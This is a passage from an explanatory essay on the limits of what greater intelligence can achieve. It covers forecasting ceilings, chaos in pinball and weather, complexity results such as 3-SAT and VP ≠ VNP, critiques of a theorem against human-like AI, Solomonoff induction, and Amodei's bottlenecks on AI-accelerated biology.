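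Part of the study roughly measured the upper limit on forecasting accuracy, which is unknown for most forecasting. The researchers asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. Training involves random choices, so even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong. By repeating 24 of the experiments nine times each, the researchers estimated that the smallest possible average error on their scale was at least 0.21. Always guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.61, and the best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

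Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to pick the better one in each. Other researchers would agree with the resulting choices an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

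These comparisons could understate the models' judgement. In the test by Baig and colleagues, a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Fable 5 scored so close to chance that this is not the most likely explanation for its result, but such a test could never show that a model judges better than people do. Only the later success or failure of the projects could show that, and the outcomes may take years to become clear.

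### What leaves room above people

Machines have gained the largest leads on problems that take many exact steps and where the computer can check its work quickly. A chess player can calculate only a few lines of play, and a mathematician can try only a few approaches a month, but a program can explore far more and discard those that fail. Each check also gives the program feedback while it is learning. It can finish millions of Go games in the time a political forecaster waits to find out whether one prediction was right.

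Even when results are easy to check, machines can't get far above people at a task if people were already close to the best possible performance, as they were in checkers. Easy checking also doesn't remove luck or supply missing information. How accurate forecasts can be depends on what information the forecaster is allowed to have, so an AI that could commission its own polls would have a higher limit than one that only read the news. Chaotic systems such as the weather limit forecasts in a different way.

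The pattern applies only partly to general intelligence, because most intellectual work mixes tasks of both kinds. Developing a drug, for example, involves designing molecules, which a computer can do quickly and partly check by simulation. It also involves choosing a disease, testing the drug on patients and persuading regulators, where progress is slower. If the parts depend on one another, as Tadepalli assumes for AI research, a huge lead in chemistry would speed up the whole project much less than it would speed up the chemistry. But a better system might move some work from the slow group to the fast one, for instance by building a simulation good enough to replace some of the trials.

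The choice of tasks also biases these comparisons. Machines are easiest to compare with people on tasks that can be scored, and they can also practise most on those tasks. The examples therefore probably overstate how far ahead a general intelligence would be on an average task. But they may understate the value of a modest lead, since a Go player who is a few stones stronger wins nearly every even game, and a trader with a 55% success rate can grow rich. A general intelligence only slightly better than people at most things could win most direct contests with them if luck mattered as little as it does in Go, or if it could repeat the contest often enough.

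## Problems that greater intelligence does not remove

Much of the luck in a physical game comes from differences too small for anyone to measure. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly these differences grow. He simplified the game to a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. If the ball strikes a disk slightly off target, it bounces off the curved edge at a slightly wrong angle and drifts further off course before it reaches the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, where L is the gap between disks and R is their radius, which gives a factor of at least 5 for these disks.

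Because the error grows this quickly, each tenfold gain in precision lets a player predict only 1.4 more bounces. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error is as large as a disk's radius. A player who could aim a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, could predict about 12.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would prevent any intelligence from predicting the ball's path beyond about 22 bounces. Heninger puts this limit at 12 because he underestimates the precision the principle allows. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, that precision is about 10^−17 metres, ten million times finer than an atom, but it adds only ten bounces to his figure. In practice, air and vibration would spoil the prediction much sooner.

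The weather behaves similarly, except that errors in small features such as single clouds grow fastest. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend useful daily forecasts by up to five days. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that chaos makes some important facts about the future unknowable at any level of intelligence.

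### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely goes near the disks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that an AI could likewise choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

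Sometimes a system can also be made predictable. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* cites a double pendulum, which swings chaotically when left alone but stands upright if its base vibrates fast enough. Frequent corrections can also keep errors small. If a player could nudge the pinball after every bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre would grow to only half a millimetre before the next nudge.

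Chaos can even reduce the force needed to steer a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA used a little leftover fuel and several passes by the Moon to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet. This worked because the engineers knew the spacecraft's path very precisely and could correct it along the way, but nobody can measure or steer the whole atmosphere that well.

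The forum post adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful planning by people, yet people do plan successfully, by finding the parts of the world that are regular. According to the post, there is no good reason to think that they have already found most of them. Heninger's advice to build skill where the world is predictable is consistent with this, so the disagreement is about how much regularity remains to be found.

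### Searches that double with every choice

Other problems are hard even for someone who knows every relevant fact. Suppose a planner must make n yes-or-no choices that meet a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices, such as "build the bridge, or close the road, or keep the factory where it is". Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. There are 2^n combinations, so every extra choice doubles the work of trying them all.

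If checking a combination takes 1,000 operations, the data centre described earlier can try every combination of 69 two-way choices in a day. Making it a million times as fast would raise the number to 89, and making it a trillion times as fast would raise it to 109.

Better methods help far more than extra speed. Researchers have long known ways to solve 3-SAT in about 1.3^n steps. If each step took as long as before, the data centre could handle about 180 choices in a day, so this change of method helps more than making the computers a trillion times faster.

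Most theorists used to believe that the base, here 1.3, could not fall below some fixed number greater than 1. This was the exponential-time hypothesis, and in October 2026 the theory blog Computational Complexity reported that OpenAI had proved it false. So for any base above 1, however close to 1, some method needs fewer steps on large enough problems, though these may again be impractically large. The result also removes the support for some of the lower bounds described earlier. For example, the 2015 proof that no method of comparing genomes could be much faster than the existing one assumed a stronger form of this hypothesis.

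### The state of P versus NP

The best-known question about such searches is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³, where n is the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose answers it can check that quickly. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. The failure of the exponential-time hypothesis does not settle whether P equals NP, because a number of steps can grow more slowly than every exponential and still faster than every power of n.

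In November, Anthropic proved a related result, known as VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published its own proof the same day. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n table by adding up a huge number of products. The permanent differs from the determinant, which is easy to calculate, only in its plus and minus signs. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a power of n.

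Theorists have regarded this problem as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes, so a much faster method could still exist.

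Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains why the proofs do not settle P versus NP. An ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, so shortcuts may be available to it that are impossible using only additions and multiplications. Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher quoted in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), thinks P versus NP will need new mathematical methods.

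### What a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open

Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP differ, some kinds of problem will always remain only approximately solvable, and that any improvement in the solutions will come from better hardware, "not higher intelligence". The travelling salesman problem seems to be a counterexample, because better methods, and not only faster computers, have improved the solutions. A method from 1976 guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, if a detour is never shorter than going direct. Programs without such a guarantee do much better in practice. One found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

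Real problems are also often easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but their program ruled out nearly all of them without checking each one.

Approximation does not always help. In 3-SAT, random choices meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that if P and NP differ, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more, even when some combination meets every condition. A planner can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the problem. A railway that cannot calculate the best timetable for 500 trains can run them at regular intervals, which is much easier to plan and may suit passengers nearly as well.

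An opponent can take away the freedom to choose an easier problem. Designers of encryption look for problems that are hard in typical cases, and anyone who wants to read a particular message has to solve the problem the designer chose. The designer may have chosen badly, however. For most other purposes, the worst case matters less. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing are already bringing most of the benefits that would follow if P = NP.

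### A theorem against human-like AI

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply the same theory to the creation of AI itself. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. The theorem states that no method can do this in a reasonable time as situations become more complex.

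The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. A computer is given example questions with their yes-or-no answers and must determine which of two cases holds: some short, fast program answers all such questions correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than random guessing. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. Repeating this would reveal which case held, depending on whether any of the programs did better than guessing. Her method would then solve the intractable problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

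Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They expect rigorous tests will always expose large differences.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the conclusion does not follow. The puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to hide its pattern, such as a cryptographic function. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns from every such source. Dr. Ingenia needs a method for only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of chess moves, for example, follows the rules of chess.

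Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, or to label the pictures in ImageNet, which programs have done well since 2012. Those programs succeeded partly because their design suited natural images, and a design might suit human behaviour in the same way. Children are another counterexample, since they learn to behave like the people around them, helped by whatever evolution built into their brains.

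One possible repair starts from the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people's working memory is small and they usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples included the written steps, the pattern might be easy to learn. He argues only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable, and he does not claim to have proved that it can be learned.

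The theorem is also about imitating people, which a capable system may not need to do. AlphaZero became better than people at chess without studying any human games.

### How much a few observations can show

Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction described earlier, has unlimited computation but still has to learn from data. Solomonoff proved a limit on its total error when it predicts a series of 0s and 1s:

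expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

K is the description length, in bits, of the process that generates the data, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. If the process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 347, however long the series is. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to that total, so on average at most about 35,000 predictions can be off by that much or more, which is 3.5% of a series of a million.

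The reason is easiest to see when the process involves no chance. The true program starts with a weight of 2^−1,000, and each wrong guess eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. After 1,000 wrong guesses, only the true program has any weight left.

This is very little data for a simple process, but the guarantee is much weaker for a complicated one. For a process with as many bits as the human genome, 6 billion, the limit is about 2 billion. A cleverer method could not avoid this if the bits were arbitrary facts, because nobody can guess coin flips right more than half the time. The limit also does not determine when the errors will come. A process might print a billion zeros before doing anything else, and no observation made during that time would reveal what comes next.

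Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is about how much a very intelligent observer could learn from very little data. A civilisation much cleverer than ours receives pictures from another universe, years apart, and works out a great deal about that universe from the first few. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

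Critics object that far too many theories would fit three frames. If the picture is 1,000 pixels high, each frame gives at most about 10 bits about the apple's height. The first two frames are needed to find its position and speed, so only the third frame's 10 bits can test theories of how it falls. That is enough to rule out about 999 in every 1,000 equally likely theories, but not to separate general relativity from Newton's theory, because their predictions near the Earth's surface differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than a millionth of a pixel.

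The rest of the picture would help, since shadows and colours contain evidence about light, and Yudkowsky mentions a bent blade of grass as evidence about forces. But his claim is weaker than it sounds, because Solomonoff's method includes every computable theory from the start, before any evidence. The hard part is gathering enough evidence to prefer the right one.

Greater intelligence is more likely to help when the evidence already exists and people have not made full use of it. Einstein arrived at general relativity largely by thinking about a fact known for centuries, that all objects fall at the same rate. His main numerical check was a small, long-known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A system that had read every scientific paper might find many such opportunities. It would do less well where the evidence is missing, as in particle physics, where researchers already have many theories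 but lack the data to choose among them.

### Waiting for experiments

The physicists' problem is one of five kinds of obstacle that Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, expects to limit what AI can do, however intelligent it becomes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists them as follows:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
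- **The need for data.** Better reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic or too tangled to predict.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that a shortage of insight delays many of these discoveries. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. He doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done one after another.

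Amdahl's law applies to drug projects as well as to programs. If a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of experiments and trials, removing all the thinking still leaves seven years. A tenfold speedup would also require cutting the experiments and trials to one year. Running a hundred drug projects at once would produce more drugs, but none would arrive sooner.

Better drugs can shorten trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth of the patients, which by a standard rule could mean 16 in each group instead of 1,600. Amodei notes that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

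Simulation can replace some experiments, but exact simulation soon becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. To describe a set of electrons exactly, a computer has to store a value for every combination of their positions. With only ten positions in each of three dimensions, every extra electron multiplies the number of values by 1,000, so a trillion times more computation would allow only four more electrons. The 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom need 10^84 values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

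Chemists therefore use approximations. In a common one, the work grows only with the cube of the number of electrons, so the same twelve orders of magnitude would allow 10,000 times as many electrons. This approximation is less accurate, and simple versions often underestimate the band gap, an important property of semiconductors, by a third or more. Greater intelligence could help a great deal in finding approximations that are both fast and accurate. A large quantum computer might also help, but that would be new hardware.

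A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees. He expects them to slow AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them, for instance by developing cell experiments or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people.

Someone still has to check those predictions. A drug against ageing might take decades to show its full effect, and a blood test that predicted the effect could shorten the trial to months. But to trust the test, researchers would need results from people followed for decades. Some of those results may already exist in the records and frozen blood samples of old medical studies, but not for a kind of treatment that nobody has tried before.
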